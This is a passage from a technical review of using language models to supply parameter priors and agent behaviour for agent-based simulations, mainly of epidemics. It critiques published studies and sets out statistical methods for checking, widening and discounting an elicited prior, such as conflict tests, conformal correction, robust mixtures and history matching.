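| Extrapolation | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Anchoring (correlation with an arbitrary number) | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

Yee and Koh treat the "rational" column as a baseline and conclude that language models are biased towards rationality. But the prompt for that column described an analytical investor who uses expected values and Bayesian updating, so the low loss aversion partly shows that the language models followed instructions. Testing their default behaviour would require a prompt without a profile. They also rate anchoring as strongly validated, although neither value is within the required 20% of the human benchmark.

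The wide range between the columns makes it hard to choose a prior. If one prompt gives a loss aversion of 1.12 and another gives 3.00, the modeller needs the human benchmark to choose between them, and with that benchmark has little need for the language model's estimate.

Yee and Koh then put the language model's extrapolation value of 0.88 into a simulated market in which half the traders extrapolate. They measured momentum, the tendency of share prices to keep moving in the same direction for some months, and the reversal that follows. Momentum was 0.18 with the language model's value, 0.12 with the human benchmark and 0.14 in real US shares. Reversal was −0.12, −0.08 and −0.10 respectively. The real market lies between the two simulations on both measures, so this test gives no reason to prefer the language model's value.

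The market simulation itself is also questionable. Let the shares' underlying value change by a random amount $\varepsilon_t$ in each period. Rational traders expect no further change, and the others expect $\theta$ times the latest change. Solving the published equations gives a price proportional to the average of the two forecasts, so that

$$p_t - p_{t-1} \;\propto\; \left(1+\tfrac{\theta}{2}\right)\varepsilon_t - \tfrac{\theta}{2}\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

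Good news pushes the price too high in one period, and part of the rise disappears in the next. Successive price changes are therefore negatively correlated (about −0.28 for $\theta = 0.88$), whereas momentum requires a positive correlation. Either the simulation contains something the published description omits, or the momentum figures are wrong.

The New York simulation by Chopra and colleagues comes closest to the town's $c$. It uses probabilities, but estimates them from repeated yes-or-no decisions by GPT-3.5, now a very old language model. In an experiment on willingness to work, the researchers queried the model three times for each type of person. Three answers can only give a probability of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the model answers yes 55% of the time, all three answers agree in about a quarter of cases, and everyone of that type then behaves identically.

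With these probabilities, the simulation forecast infections with a mean squared error of 95, compared with 2,915 for a simulation with hand-written rules. But the hand-written rules did not include isolation. The researchers also fitted the contact rate $\beta$ to the case numbers in both versions, and a fitted $\beta$ can compensate for a wrong overall level of isolation. The better forecast is therefore some evidence that isolation changed over time roughly as GPT-3.5's answers implied, but not that its level was right. The study compared willingness to work with official labour statistics and found a positive correlation in three of New York's five boroughs, but it made no such comparison for isolation.

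### Values proposed during fitting

A language model can also supply numbers after the modeller has seen the data, during the search for values that fit. *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* tested this on a simulation of anal cancer. The simulation moves a population between health states at given rates and is not agent-based. The ten unknown parameters were the yearly probabilities that a precancerous lesion regresses, one for each age group from 30–34 to 75–79.

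The language model, Qwen3.6 27B, received a description of the simulation and its parameters, the real rates of cancer by age, and all earlier attempts with their errors. It then proposed ten new values and gave a written reason. A program ran the simulation with these values and returned the result. After 16 runs, the typical error was about 27 times smaller than that of a modern optimisation method after 110 runs. The language model's search took four to seven times as long on the researchers' computers, because the model was slower than the simulation.

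This is a good result for a search method, but the numbers are not priors, because the language model had access to the target. A close fit also does not establish that the numbers are realistic. The simulated cancer rates closely matched the real ones even though the fitted probabilities jumped up and down from one age group to the next, which makes no clinical sense. The rates probably still matched because a lesion that persists at 50 can become a cancer at 60, so a value that is too low for one age group can compensate for one that is too high for the next.

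The jumps disappeared when the researchers required that the probability never rise with age, a constraint based on clinicians' knowledge. For Qwen3.6, this took one sentence in the prompt. Without the constraint, the model's values were implausible even though it had a description of what each parameter meant.

### One prompt, four epidemics

In the epidemic game of Ferencz and colleagues, language models make the daily decisions of about 456 simulated people. Quarantine is safe but earns fewer points than staying active. The game copies one that students played at the American University of Iraq-Baghdad, and the simulated people's health beliefs, such as how severe they think an infection would be, come from the students' survey answers.

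The four language models received identical prompts. Llama 3 70B kept people in quarantine longest and had the fewest infections, while Nemotron 120B had a higher peak. A modeller who calculated $c$ from the share in quarantine would have got a different value depending on the language model, even though the disease and the people were the same.

Some of this difference may be due to chance, because the simulation ran only once with each language model. The researchers repeated the same decisions ten times to measure consistency, on a scale from 0.5 for a coin flip to 1 for the same decision every time. Llama scored close to 1, but Nemotron scored only about 0.6, so a second run with Nemotron could have gone quite differently.

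Ferencz and colleagues then told the simulated people that they lived in China, Iraq, Kenya or the United Kingdom. They ran this test with only one language model, GPT-OSS 120B. In every country, few people quarantined in the first three days, and the share in quarantine peaked at 58–65% on the sixth day. The differences between countries were not statistically significant (p = 0.97), and the final number of infections varied by only 11.

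The language model may have treated people in all four countries alike, but the test could easily have missed a difference. It compared the countries' daily quarantine rates without matching the days. The rates ranged from a few per cent to over 60% within a week, and this variation would have hidden a steady gap of several points between countries. By the end, 96–98% of people in every country had been infected, which left little room for the totals to differ. The researchers call the result ambiguous because the prompt used the country only to adjust the risk of infection and did not mention local norms or trust in government.

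Health beliefs and the cost of quarantine explained little of the behaviour of either the student players (a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.072) or the simulated people (0.055), but this similarity does not show that the two groups behaved alike. For the students, the effect of the cost depended on how strong their health beliefs were, and the simulated people did not reproduce this. A simulation of sick pay would need to get this right, because sick pay lowers the cost of staying at home.

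The way a modeller builds a language model into a simulation can matter as much as the choice of model. *LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2026) simulated nine farming households that share a river in Central Asia. In one version, a language model decided how many fields each household would irrigate. Under the same instruction to be selfish, the poorest household's budget after a century was −7,133 with DeepSeek-R1 and −1,215 with QwQ-32B.

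In another version, the language model also wrote the rules of the game between neighbours. Its rules allowed only "high" or "low" irrigation, and even when the researchers allowed any number of fields from 0 to 10, the model never chose 0. Households kept planting while their debts grew. An expert's version of the game avoided most of this debt. Shi and colleagues did not compare any version with what farmers on the river did, so these results show only how strongly the outcome depends on the modeller's choices.

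### The right average from the wrong people

A simulation can reproduce a group's average behaviour even if the simulated members behave unlike real people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by exploiting a cooperative neighbour, but everyone does worse if nobody cooperates. In an earlier experiment, hundreds of people had played the game repeatedly, each connected to a few neighbours. The researchers put language models in the same positions and called the two choices "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

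Llama 4 was chosen from nine language models because its overall level of cooperation was closest to the human level, so the match in the average is partly a result of this selection. As in the human experiment, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off. The table shows how often individual players cooperated. Players' neighbours stayed the same in the fixed networks and changed every round in the changing ones.

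| Network | Human average | Human spread (SD) | Llama 4 average | Llama 4 spread (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 0.368 | 0.170 | 0.291 | 0.069 |
| Changing grid | 0.292 | 0.209 | 0.238 | 0.047 |
| Fixed, unequal numbers of neighbours | 0.405 | 0.158 | 0.314 | 0.148 |
| Changing, unequal numbers of neighbours | 0.322 | 0.209 | 0.361 | 0.089 |

The simulated players were much too alike in three of the four networks. The variation among them was nearly right only in the fourth, where players had different but fixed numbers of neighbours, perhaps because their situations differed more. Changing the language model's randomness or giving the players different backgrounds made little difference, and a second language model, Qwen3 32B, also produced too little variation.

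Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared the results with an imaginary population in which everyone cooperates with the same probability, set to the average human cooperation rate. In two of the networks, the changing grid and the fixed network with unequal neighbours, this population was closer to the human distribution than Llama 4 was. Its average is correct by construction, which gives it an advantage, but a good imitation of people should still beat it.

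The rules behind the decisions differed too. People were more likely to cooperate if more of their neighbours had just done so. After exploiting their neighbours, Llama 4's players on the fixed grid were less likely to cooperate if more of those neighbours had just cooperated. Replacing a fifth of the players with ones that chose at random brought some measures closer to the human data, but the decision rules still did not match people's.

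Such differences can matter a great deal in an epidemic. Suppose half the people in the town meet three times as many others as the other half. A busy person is more likely to catch the disease and more likely to pass it on, so with random mixing the reproduction number $R$ is proportional to the average of $a^2(1-c)$, where $a$ is a person's number of contacts and $c$ is their probability of isolating. If $R$ is 1.3 when everyone isolates with probability 0.35, changing only who isolates gives the following results.

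| Busy half isolates | Quiet half isolates | Average over residents | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35% | 35% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 60% | 35% | 1.7 |
| 60% | 10% | 35% | 0.9 |

A prior centred on 0.35 would be right about the average in all three towns, but only the first two have a large outbreak. The width of the prior does not help to tell them apart, because it expresses how unsure the modeller is about the average, not how much people differ from each other. A modeller who gives every agent its own draw from Beta(55, 45) treats that uncertainty as variation between people, and creates a town where almost everyone has a tendency to isolate between 0.45 and 0.65.

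The timing of decisions can also matter, even when the average is right. *Shifting Power* (Vidler and Walsh, 2025) simulated the Australian government bond market, where dealers need clients who are willing to trade. In the original version, 20% of clients were available on average. In a second version, GPT-4o mini decided whether each client wanted to trade, and average availability was 22.8%. But the dealers survived for an average of 365 steps instead of 1,136, and the share of clients' assets that changed hands fell from 90% to 7%.

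The refusals came in clusters. The share of clients who agreed to trade over ten decisions ranged from 0% to 100%, and dealers ran into trouble when many refused at once. If the answers had been independent and 57% had agreed, as in the long-run average, all ten decisions would have been refusals only about once in 4,600 sets of ten.

A shared language model could produce such clusters, because agents that are too alike may all change their minds together. The formula for the average of correlated experts' estimates also applies to the share of agents who say yes. For a hundred agents who each say yes with probability 0.57, the standard deviation of that share is 5 percentage points if their answers are independent, but 23 points if the correlation between any two answers is 0.2. The total therefore varies too much when the agents are too alike. In the town, if everyone isolated one week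 and went out again the next, infections would come in waves, which a constant $c$ with the same average would not produce.

### Knowing a relationship and acting it out

Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind found that a language model can be accurate on facts about a group without imitating its members well. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B profiles of 224 people who inject drugs, once with stable housing and once as homeless, and asked for each person's behaviour over four weeks. The answers are meant as decisions for a future simulation, which the researchers did not run.

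One of the 28 known relationships in the test is that people who inject drugs more often tend to smoke or snort them less. All three language models gave the correct direction when asked directly. But in the behaviour they generated, the correlation between injecting and smoking or snorting was +0.85 for Claude and +0.45 for GPT-OSS. DeepSeek's correlation had the right sign but was only −0.07.

Some outcomes did not vary. In Claude's and DeepSeek's answers, none of the 224 people received addiction treatment, whether or not they had a home, and in DeepSeek's answers nobody overdosed. A simulation built on these answers could not show what happens when more people start treatment, because no one in its starting population would ever start.

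Where the language models did get the direction right, they may have exaggerated. All three had homeless people inject in public more often, by 34 to 56 percentage points. A meta-analysis cited in the study found that the odds are 4.23 times as high for homeless people. If an odds ratio is $k$, the largest possible difference between the two probabilities is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}-1}{\sqrt{k}+1}$$

which for 4.23 is about 35 percentage points. GPT-OSS's difference was just below this limit, DeepSeek's was slightly above it, and Claude's, at 56 points, was far above it. The comparison is rough, because the language models gave the share of a person's injections that happen in public, not the share of people who do this. Still, the size of Claude's effect looks more like a stereotype of homelessness than an estimate.

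Rephrasing the prompt without changing its meaning also changed the direction of the effect of housing in 7% of comparisons for DeepSeek, 17% for Claude and 43% for GPT-OSS. The models' direct answers about relationships were more stable. This favours asking a model for a number over having it act out behaviour, at least for relationships that researchers have already published. But the direct questions were mainly about the direction of a relationship, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of a probability such as $c$.

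### Contacts checked against hospital admissions

The most informative comparison with real data comes from Mao, Li and colleagues, who simulated COVID-19 in France. They gave language models diaries in which people had recorded everyone they met on a normal day before the pandemic. For each week from March 2020 to July 2021, the models decided which of these contacts would still take place, given the restrictions and the state of the epidemic. The researchers then calculated how often different age groups met and used the result in an epidemic simulation.

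During the first lockdown, average daily contacts fell from 12.67 to between 3.15 and 3.74, depending on the language model. An estimate based on people's recorded movements was 3.44. No survey measured contacts directly in those weeks, so the researchers used hospital admissions to judge which estimate was closest.

The researchers fitted the simulation to total admissions with a correction factor, which multiplies all contacts in a period by the same number. A factor of 1 means no correction was needed. The fit did not use admissions by age, and the factor can't change which age groups meet each other, so the age-specific figures served as a separate test. They also ran the simulation with pre-pandemic contacts that never changed.

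| Source of contacts | Median correcting factor | Error for adults | Error for seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged since before the pandemic | 0.48 | +24.0% | −10.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.59 | +10.2% | −2.9% |
| Grok 3 mini | 1.37 | +11.6% | −2.1% |

Simulated total admissions were within 4% of the real figure for every source of contacts. The unchanged contacts, which do not account for the lockdowns, matched the total as well as any other source. The correcting factor halved all contacts, and the excess of adult patients almost cancelled the shortage of older ones. A hospital manager who saw only the total would have no reason to distrust the simulation and would prepare too few beds for older patients.

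A matching total does not validate the parameters behind it, because the modeller has usually adjusted something to produce the match, and errors in different groups can cancel. A stronger test uses data that were left out of the fit and would look different if the parameter in question were wrong. Admissions by age provide such a test for assumptions about who meets whom. They would be a much weaker test of the overall number of contacts, which the correcting factor had already adjusted.

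On the age-specific test, GPT-4o mini and Grok 3 mini did clearly better than the unchanged contacts, so their decisions contained information about how people of different ages responded to the epidemic. The estimate based on recorded movements also did well, particularly for adults and seniors, but no source was best for every age group.

The language models had a greater advantage in forecasts. The researchers predicted admissions for the next four weeks from 13 starting dates in autumn 2020, using GPT-4o mini. They scored the forecasts with a measure that penalises both large errors and wide intervals, so lower scores are better. The GPT-4o mini version averaged 1,298, compared with 2,443 for the version based on movements and more than 3,000 for three purely statistical methods. Its 95% intervals contained the real figure 96% of the time.

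The version using movement data was at a disadvantage, however, because future movements were unknown. It kept contacts fixed for four weeks, while GPT-4o mini could reduce them as the simulated epidemic grew. For the first week, the best statistical method did equally well. The largest errors came just before the second lockdown, which the forecasts did not predict. Even when the researchers supplied the actual policies in advance, the average error grew from 2.8% after one week to 21.7% after four.

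The researchers also used the simulation to estimate the effects of policies that France did not adopt, such as a later lockdown or closed schools. Nobody can check these estimates directly. The good forecasts support them to some extent, but the French data come from one much-discussed pandemic, so they can't show how the method would perform with a new disease.

### Too alike, too obedient, too rational?

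Of the three suspected assumptions, the studies above provide the best evidence that language models make the first, that people are all much the same. Llama 4's players differed too little from each other, two language models gave all 224 drug users the same treatment status, and personas hardly changed the estimates of simulated expert panels. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that groups of language models are more homogeneous than human society. This suggests eliciting a prior by asking separately about people with and without sick pay, or with many and few contacts, rather than for a single $c$, though the separate answers may not differ by the right amount.

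It is less clear that language models overestimate how often people do what society approves of. Ferencz and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may favour responsible answers such as going into quarantine. The French study offers some support, because the contact estimates from GPT-4o mini and Grok 3 mini needed larger upward corrections than those based on movements, which had a median factor of 1.20. These two models may have overestimated how strictly people followed the rules. But the estimates from Gemini 2.5 Flash needed a factor of only 1.13.

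Other results go against this assumption. *Rationality Check!* found language models more inclined to cooperate than people, but Llama 4's players cooperated less than the humans in three of the four networks. A language model biased toward presenting drug users favorably would probably not have left all of them without treatment. These results give no basis for lowering every elicited $c$ by a fixed amount to correct for excessive obedience.

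*Rationality Check!* reports very high collective rationality. Yee and Koh found little loss aversion, but only after asking for a rational investor, which weakens the result as evidence of rationality. Even then, the investor was more overconfident than people are. Its stated intervals contained the true value 47% of the time, compared with 65% for people.

Both studies also tested how language models behave, whereas an elicited prior depends on how they predict people will behave. A language model could play a patient who weighs every risk correctly and still estimate that only a third of real patients stay at home. It could also mistakenly estimate $c$ by working out what a sensible person would do. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), which uses language models as bank depositors, treats their behaviour as a "conservative prior" that needs validation. Validating an estimate of $c$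 would mean asking a model for the isolation rate directly and comparing the answer with what infected people did.

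## Checking and discounting an elicited prior

Few modellers can compare an elicited isolation rate directly with what infected people did. They can run easier checks, some of them before any data exist, and they can limit how much a wrong prior affects the results.

### Tracing a prior to published values

A sensible first step is to find out whether anyone has measured the parameter. Distribird, a tool by Süli and colleagues, automates this. A language model writes search queries for two databases of academic papers, reads the full texts, extracts the reported values and rates how closely each study matches the request. The tool then fits a distribution to the values. With five or more values, it picks the best-fitting of several standard distributions. With two to four, it increases their standard deviation by 50%. With one, it uses the paper's stated uncertainty or, if the paper states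 none, a scale of half the value. If the search finds nothing, the tool returns a wide prior centred on the middle of the permitted range and labels it uninformative. For $c$, the share of infected people who isolate, that prior would be centred on 0.5 with a scale of 0.25.

All this work does not make the priors more accurate. Süli and colleagues tested 24 parameters from ten fields and set aside seven whose best-fitting values lay implausibly close to the upper limit. They scored a prior as 100% accurate if it peaked exactly at the value that fits the data best. On the other 17 parameters, accuracy averaged 83–84% with Distribird and 76–84% with a single prompt to the same language models. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each reached 84% with a single prompt. Distribird needed about 80 calls to the language model and 20 to 40 minutes per parameter.

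Distribird is more useful for declining requests. Single prompts had produced confident priors for parameters without a sound answer in 11 of 30 cases, but Distribird flagged all five such parameters with each of three language models. It also accepted the one real parameter in the test. However, the test had only six requests, and in the main benchmark the tool marked 29% of its results for real parameters as suspicious. A flag is therefore a reason to check a parameter more closely but isn't enough to discard it.

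Distribird also records the sources of its numbers. Its prior for the incubation period of COVID-19 used 85 values from 43 papers, and a reader who distrusts one of those papers can remove it. For $c$, this record could matter more than the fit. The five British figures for self-isolation average 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.21, and five values are enough for the tool's highest confidence level if the language model rates the studies as relevant. But one of the five measures what people intended to do. A reader needs the record, not just "0.55, high confidence", to find that figure and drop it, which lowers the average to 0.51.

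### Scored questions and wider intervals

If nobody has published a value for the parameter, the modeller can test the language model on seed questions. Cooke's scores work here too, but even a simple count of the intervals that contain the true value is informative. If the language model gives 95% intervals for twenty seeds, the chance that 16 or fewer contain the true value is less than 2% if it is calibrated and about 96% if its real coverage is 65%. Twenty questions are therefore usually enough to reveal serious overconfidence, and the direction of the errors indicates whether the centres of the intervals tend to be too high or too low.

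Split conformal prediction turns the same answers into a correction. Hobor and colleagues used it on intervals whose coverage was far below 95%. For each scored question $i$, let $\hat y_i$ be the estimate, $y_i$ the true value and $w_i$ the full width of the stated interval. The score is the error relative to that width:

$$s_i = \frac{|y_i-\hat y_i|}{w_i}$$

The analyst sorts the $n$ scores and takes the $k$-th smallest as $\hat q$, where $k$ is $0.95\,(n+1)$ rounded up. The corrected interval for a new question runs from $\hat y - \hat q\,w$ to $\hat y + \hat q\,w$.

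This works because, if the new question resembles the scored ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores. The chance that it is no larger than $\hat q$ is then at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least 95%. Because $k$ cannot exceed $n$, a 95% interval requires at least 19 scored questions. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15, which is too few for a 95% interval. They set aside up to 30 questions for each combination of language model, reasoning effort and dataset. With 30, $\hat q$ is the largest score, so a single bad answer determines the width of every corrected interval.

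Hobor and colleagues typically found values of $\hat q$ between 2 and 5. They describe this as widening the intervals two to five times, but the corrected interval extends $\hat q$ full widths on each side of the estimate, so it is four to ten times as wide as the original. The 95% interval of Beta(55, 45) is about 0.2 wide. With $\hat q = 2$, the corrected interval runs from 0.15 to 0.95, and with $\hat q = 5$ it covers every possible value of $c$. The correction may therefore leave the modeller with little more than a flat prior.

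The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new question is like another random draw from the pool of scored questions. Seed questions about salaries and cholesterol therefore give no guarantee for $c$. Isolation rates from unpublished regional surveys would be a much better pool, and questions about vaccination appointments or mask wearing might be acceptable, but nobody can prove that $c$ belongs in either pool. Even if it does, the 95% holds only on average over many questions, and the correction does not move a wrong centre.

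### Running the simulation before the data arrive

The next check is to draw parameters from the prior, run the simulation and look at the outcomes. *principled bayesian workflow* describes this as an iterative process of working out the consequences of the assumptions and comparing them with expert knowledge that is not yet in the model. An epidemiologist may have no firm opinion about whether $c$ is 0.55 but may know that similar diseases have spread widely in similar towns. About 84% of draws from Beta(55, 45) lead to no large outbreak, which should make the epidemiologist suspicious of that prior.

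Each run tests all the priors and rules together, so a strange outcome does not show which of them caused it. A plausible outcome is only weak support for the priors, since an isolation rate that is too high can offset a contact rate that is too high. Modellers may also be tempted to adjust the prior until the simulated epidemics look right. Each adjustment builds their expectations about the result into the prior, so it is worth keeping the original version and a record of the changes.

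### When the data conflict with the prior

Real data allow a more formal test. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, used the posterior to estimate a model's parameters and the predictive distribution to criticise the model. The predictive distribution gives the probability of every possible dataset if the prior is right. If the real dataset is among the least probable, something is wrong with the prior or the rest of the model.

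Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, adapted the test to examine the prior alone. They first check whether the data could plausibly come from the assumed type of process at all, and only then test the prior, using just the part of the data that carries information about the parameter. For $c$, this is the number of isolators $t$ among $n$ infected people. Under a Beta($a$, $b$) prior, its probability is

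$$m(t) = \binom{n}{t}\,\frac{B(t+a,\; n-t+b)}{B(a,b)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. The p-value is the total probability of all counts that are no more probable than the observed one.

With Beta(55, 45) and 100 people, the expected count is 55. Its standard deviation is about 7, which combines the uncertainty about $c$ with chance variation in who isolates. A count of 35 is 2.9 standard deviations below that, and the normal approximation gives a p-value of about 0.004 (the exact sum is 0.005). Penn (2026) also expresses the p-value in bits, as $-\log_2 p$, in *bayprior*, a software package for documenting priors in clinical trials. Here that is almost 8 bits, about as surprising as eight heads in a row.

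The wider prior Beta(5.5, 4.5) has the same wrong centre, but its standard deviation for the count is nearly 16. Its p-value is about 0.2, which is reasonable because 0.35 is well within the range the prior allows. A flat prior can never conflict with the count because it makes every count from 0 to 100 equally probable. *Bayesian Hypothesis Assessment in Two-arm Trials Using Relative Belief Ratios* (2014) warns that a diffuse prior can avoid conflict in this way and still bias an analysis.

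The test often misses a bad prior in small samples. If the true $c$ is 0.35 and the modeller treats a p-value below 0.05 as a conflict, the test catches Beta(55, 45) in about 88% of samples of 100 people, 62% of samples of 50 and 25% of samples of 20. A modeller with only 20 observations relies heavily on the prior and is least able to test it. Penn notes that such tests usually lack the power for a yes-or-no decision. Penn also notes that the package's five measures of conflict all depend on the same distance between prior and data, so five good results count as a single piece of evidence.

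A more serious limitation is that the prior and the data can be wrong in the same direction. Suppose 35% of people isolate but 55% say in a survey that they do, and the language model was trained on similar surveys. A count of 55 in 100 then agrees perfectly with a Beta(55, 45) prior, and the update produces Beta(110, 90), which is narrower but has the same wrong centre. Zou and Liu point out that their own methods for deciding how far to trust a prior have this weakness, because these methods only compare the elicited centre with the data. A good prior can also conflict with a bad survey, and the p-value is the same whichever is wrong.

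Case numbers are a weaker test than a survey, since they depend on $c$ only through $R$. Beta(55, 45) and the earlier prior for $R_0$, correctly centred on 2, together predict an $R$ of about 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.25 on the log scale. Even if the case data show that $R$ is exactly 1.3, that is only 1.5 standard deviations from the prediction, and the p-value is about 0.13. The wide prior for $R_0$ hides the large error in the prior for $c$.

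An agent-based simulation usually has no formula for $m(t)$. Chakraborty, Nott and Evans (2022), in *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference*, developed a version that needs only simulated data. It draws many parameter values from the prior, runs the simulation with each and reduces every output to a few summary numbers. It then fits a mixture of normal distributions to the parameters and summaries together. From this mixture it can calculate an approximate posterior for any dataset without running the simulation again. The test measures how far the data move the prior:

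$$G = \int p(\theta \mid y)\,\log\frac{p(\theta \mid y)}{p(\theta)}\;d\theta$$

The p-value is the share of simulated datasets that move the prior at least as far as the real data do. The test can miss a conflict if the summary numbers leave out the information about $c$ or if the mixture fits badly.

### Limiting the influence of a bad prior

One response to a conflict is to weaken the prior until the conflict disappears. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) suggests this for priors over several categories, and Chakraborty and colleagues give a search method for simulations. But a prior that barely passes the test can still distort the estimate. If 35 of 100 people isolate, a prior centred on 0.55 passes at the 5% level once its weight drops to about 30 people, yet it still raises the estimate from 0.35 to 0.40. The test also misses many bad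 priors, so choosing a discount before seeing the data is safer.

A power prior discounts earlier data by raising their likelihood to a power $\delta$ between 0 and 1, so that they count as fewer observations. If the modeller treats Beta(55, 45) as a hundred imaginary people, $\delta = 0.1$ turns it into Beta(5.5, 4.5). Penn's package sets $\delta$ to meet a target Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another. Renda and colleagues found that a prior elicited from a language model is worth about five observations, which would suggest a $\delta$ of roughly 0.05 for a prior treated as a hundred people.

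The power prior discounts good and bad priors equally. A robust mixture adjusts to the data. It gives, say, 80% of the probability to the elicited prior and 20% to a flat one, so that

$$p(c) = 0.8\;\mathrm{Beta}(55,45) + 0.2\;\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$$

Bayes' theorem then updates the two shares as well as the distributions. The observed count, 35 isolators in 100, is about ten times as probable under the flat part as under the elicited part, so the elicited part's share falls from 80% to 29%. A count of 55 in 100 would raise it to 96%.

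A third method keeps the elicited centre and ignores the stated scale. Zou and Liu treat the scale as unknown and choose the value that makes the data most probable. If there are $p$ parameters with elicited centres $m_j$, and the data give independent estimates $z_j$ from $n$ observations with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the result is

$$\hat\tau^2 = \max\left(0,\;\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}(z_j-m_j)^2-\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)$$

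The first term is the average squared gap between the elicited centres and the data, and the second is the average squared gap that noise alone would produce. If the first term is no larger than the second, the scale is zero and the estimate equals the elicited centre.

The table shows the three methods applied to the town. The elicited centre of 0.55 is wrong in the first two columns of results. In the last column it is right, but the sample happens to be low.

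| Prior | True $c$ 0.35, 7 of 20 isolate | True $c$ 0.35, 35 of 100 isolate | True $c$ 0.55, 9 of 20 isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited, Beta(55, 45) | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Power prior, $\delta = 0.1$ | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Robust mixture | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Scale set by the data | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The mixture keeps nearly all the benefit of a good prior and removes most of the harm of a bad one with 100 observations, but not with 20. The scale set by the data looks best overall, partly by luck. With one parameter, it depends on a single gap between the sample and the prior's centre, so if the sample happened to fall near a wrong centre, the method would give that centre full weight. Zou and Liu apply the method to several coefficients at once, and it is guaranteed to beat a flat prior on average only when there are at least five.

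In Zou and Liu's tests with random coefficients, taking the scale from the data cut the harm from the elicited prior about fourfold, and the mixture halved the remaining harm. Where the elicited centre was good, the language model's own scale did slightly better than the scale from the data. Zou and Liu also tried a rule that either accepted the elicited prior or replaced it. On an air-quality dataset, the rule accepted a harmful prior every time. Across 40 external tests, its error was up to 13.9% above that of the better of the two options, compared with at most 7.5% for the mixture.

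Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, can also set the discount. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, chose regression coefficients $\beta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(\beta-\mu)^{\top}P\,(\beta-\mu)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the misfit to the data, $\mu$ contains the elicited centres and $P$ sets how firmly each coefficient stays near its centre. Cross-validation picks the overall strength $\lambda$. They then predicted outcomes in a different population, such as patients from another hospital. On four of five datasets the elicited centres reduced the error compared with centres of zero, by up to 7.9%.

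Langseth and colleagues also built placebo priors by moving the coefficients to the wrong features or flipping their signs at random. Comparisons with these placebos indicate that the benefit came from what the prior contained about each feature, not from its general size. A modeller with many elicited parameters could run a similar test by exchanging priors between parameters of the same type. If the simulation predicts new data as well with the exchanged priors as with the original ones, the elicited values have contributed nothing specific to individual parameters. Choosing among candidate priors by cross-validation was less successful. The differences in score were smaller than their noise, so the procedure avoided the worst prior but could not reliably find the best.

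### Sensitivity analysis and fitting

Checking every elicited prior this closely takes time, and global sensitivity analysis helps to decide which ones deserve it. The modeller varies all parameters together and calculates how much of the variation in the output comes from each. For an output $Y$, the share due to $c$ alone is

$$S_c = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid c]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

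The same set of runs can also reveal combinations of parameters that matter only together.

An overconfident prior distorts this calculation. With the prior for $R_0$ above, $c$ accounts for about 20% of the variance of $\ln R$ if its prior is Beta(55, 45), and about 75% if its prior is Beta(5.5, 4.5). A modeller who uses the narrow prior would conclude that the research budget should go to $R_0$, only because the language model understated the uncertainty in $c$. It is better to run the sensitivity analysis over the widened interval, or over the whole range that anyone considers possible.

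History matching uses real data to rule out parameter values instead of ranking them. For a parameter setting $x$, observed outcome $z$ and expected simulation output $f(x)$, the modeller calculates

$$I(x) = \frac{|z-f(x)|}{\sqrt{V_{\text{obs}}+V_{\text{sim}}+V_{\text{gap}}}}$$

The three variances represent errors in the observation, uncertainty about the simulation's expected output and the simulation's imperfect match with reality. Modellers usually rule out settings with an $I$ above 3. The method needs only a range for each parameter, so it uses the limits of an elicited prior and not its shape.

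Suppose 42% of the town fell ill and the combined standard deviation is 3 percentage points. If $R_0$ is known to be 2, only values of $c$ between about 0.30 and 0.39 remain plausible, which rules out the elicited 0.55. If $R_0$ could be anything from 1.3 to 3.1, every $c$ from 0 to about 0.61 is plausible for some $R_0$ in that range. History matching shows this ambiguity, whereas a search for the single best fit would return only one pair of values. If every setting is ruled out, either the ranges are too narrow or the rules are wrong.

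Approximate Bayesian computation, which keeps the parameter draws whose simulated output resembles the data, can hide a conflict between the prior and the data. Many modellers keep a fixed proportion of the runs, such as the closest 1%, even if none of them fits well. With $R_0 = 2$ and a thousand draws from Beta(55, 45), the ten closest runs would typically infect about 25% of the town instead of the observed 42%. They would still produce a smooth posterior for $c$, centred near 0.42. To notice the problem, the modeller has to check how far the kept runs are from the data, or keep only runs within a fixed distance, which would leave almost none of the thousand.

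A simulation that fits its data closely still needs to be tested against other data. Schulze, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Based Modelling of Social-Ecological Systems*, recommend comparing the output with patterns that the modellers did not use, and preferably did not know about, while they built and fitted the simulation. To test $c$, modellers should use a pattern that changes when people isolate more, even if $R$ stays the same, such as absences from work among people with symptoms.

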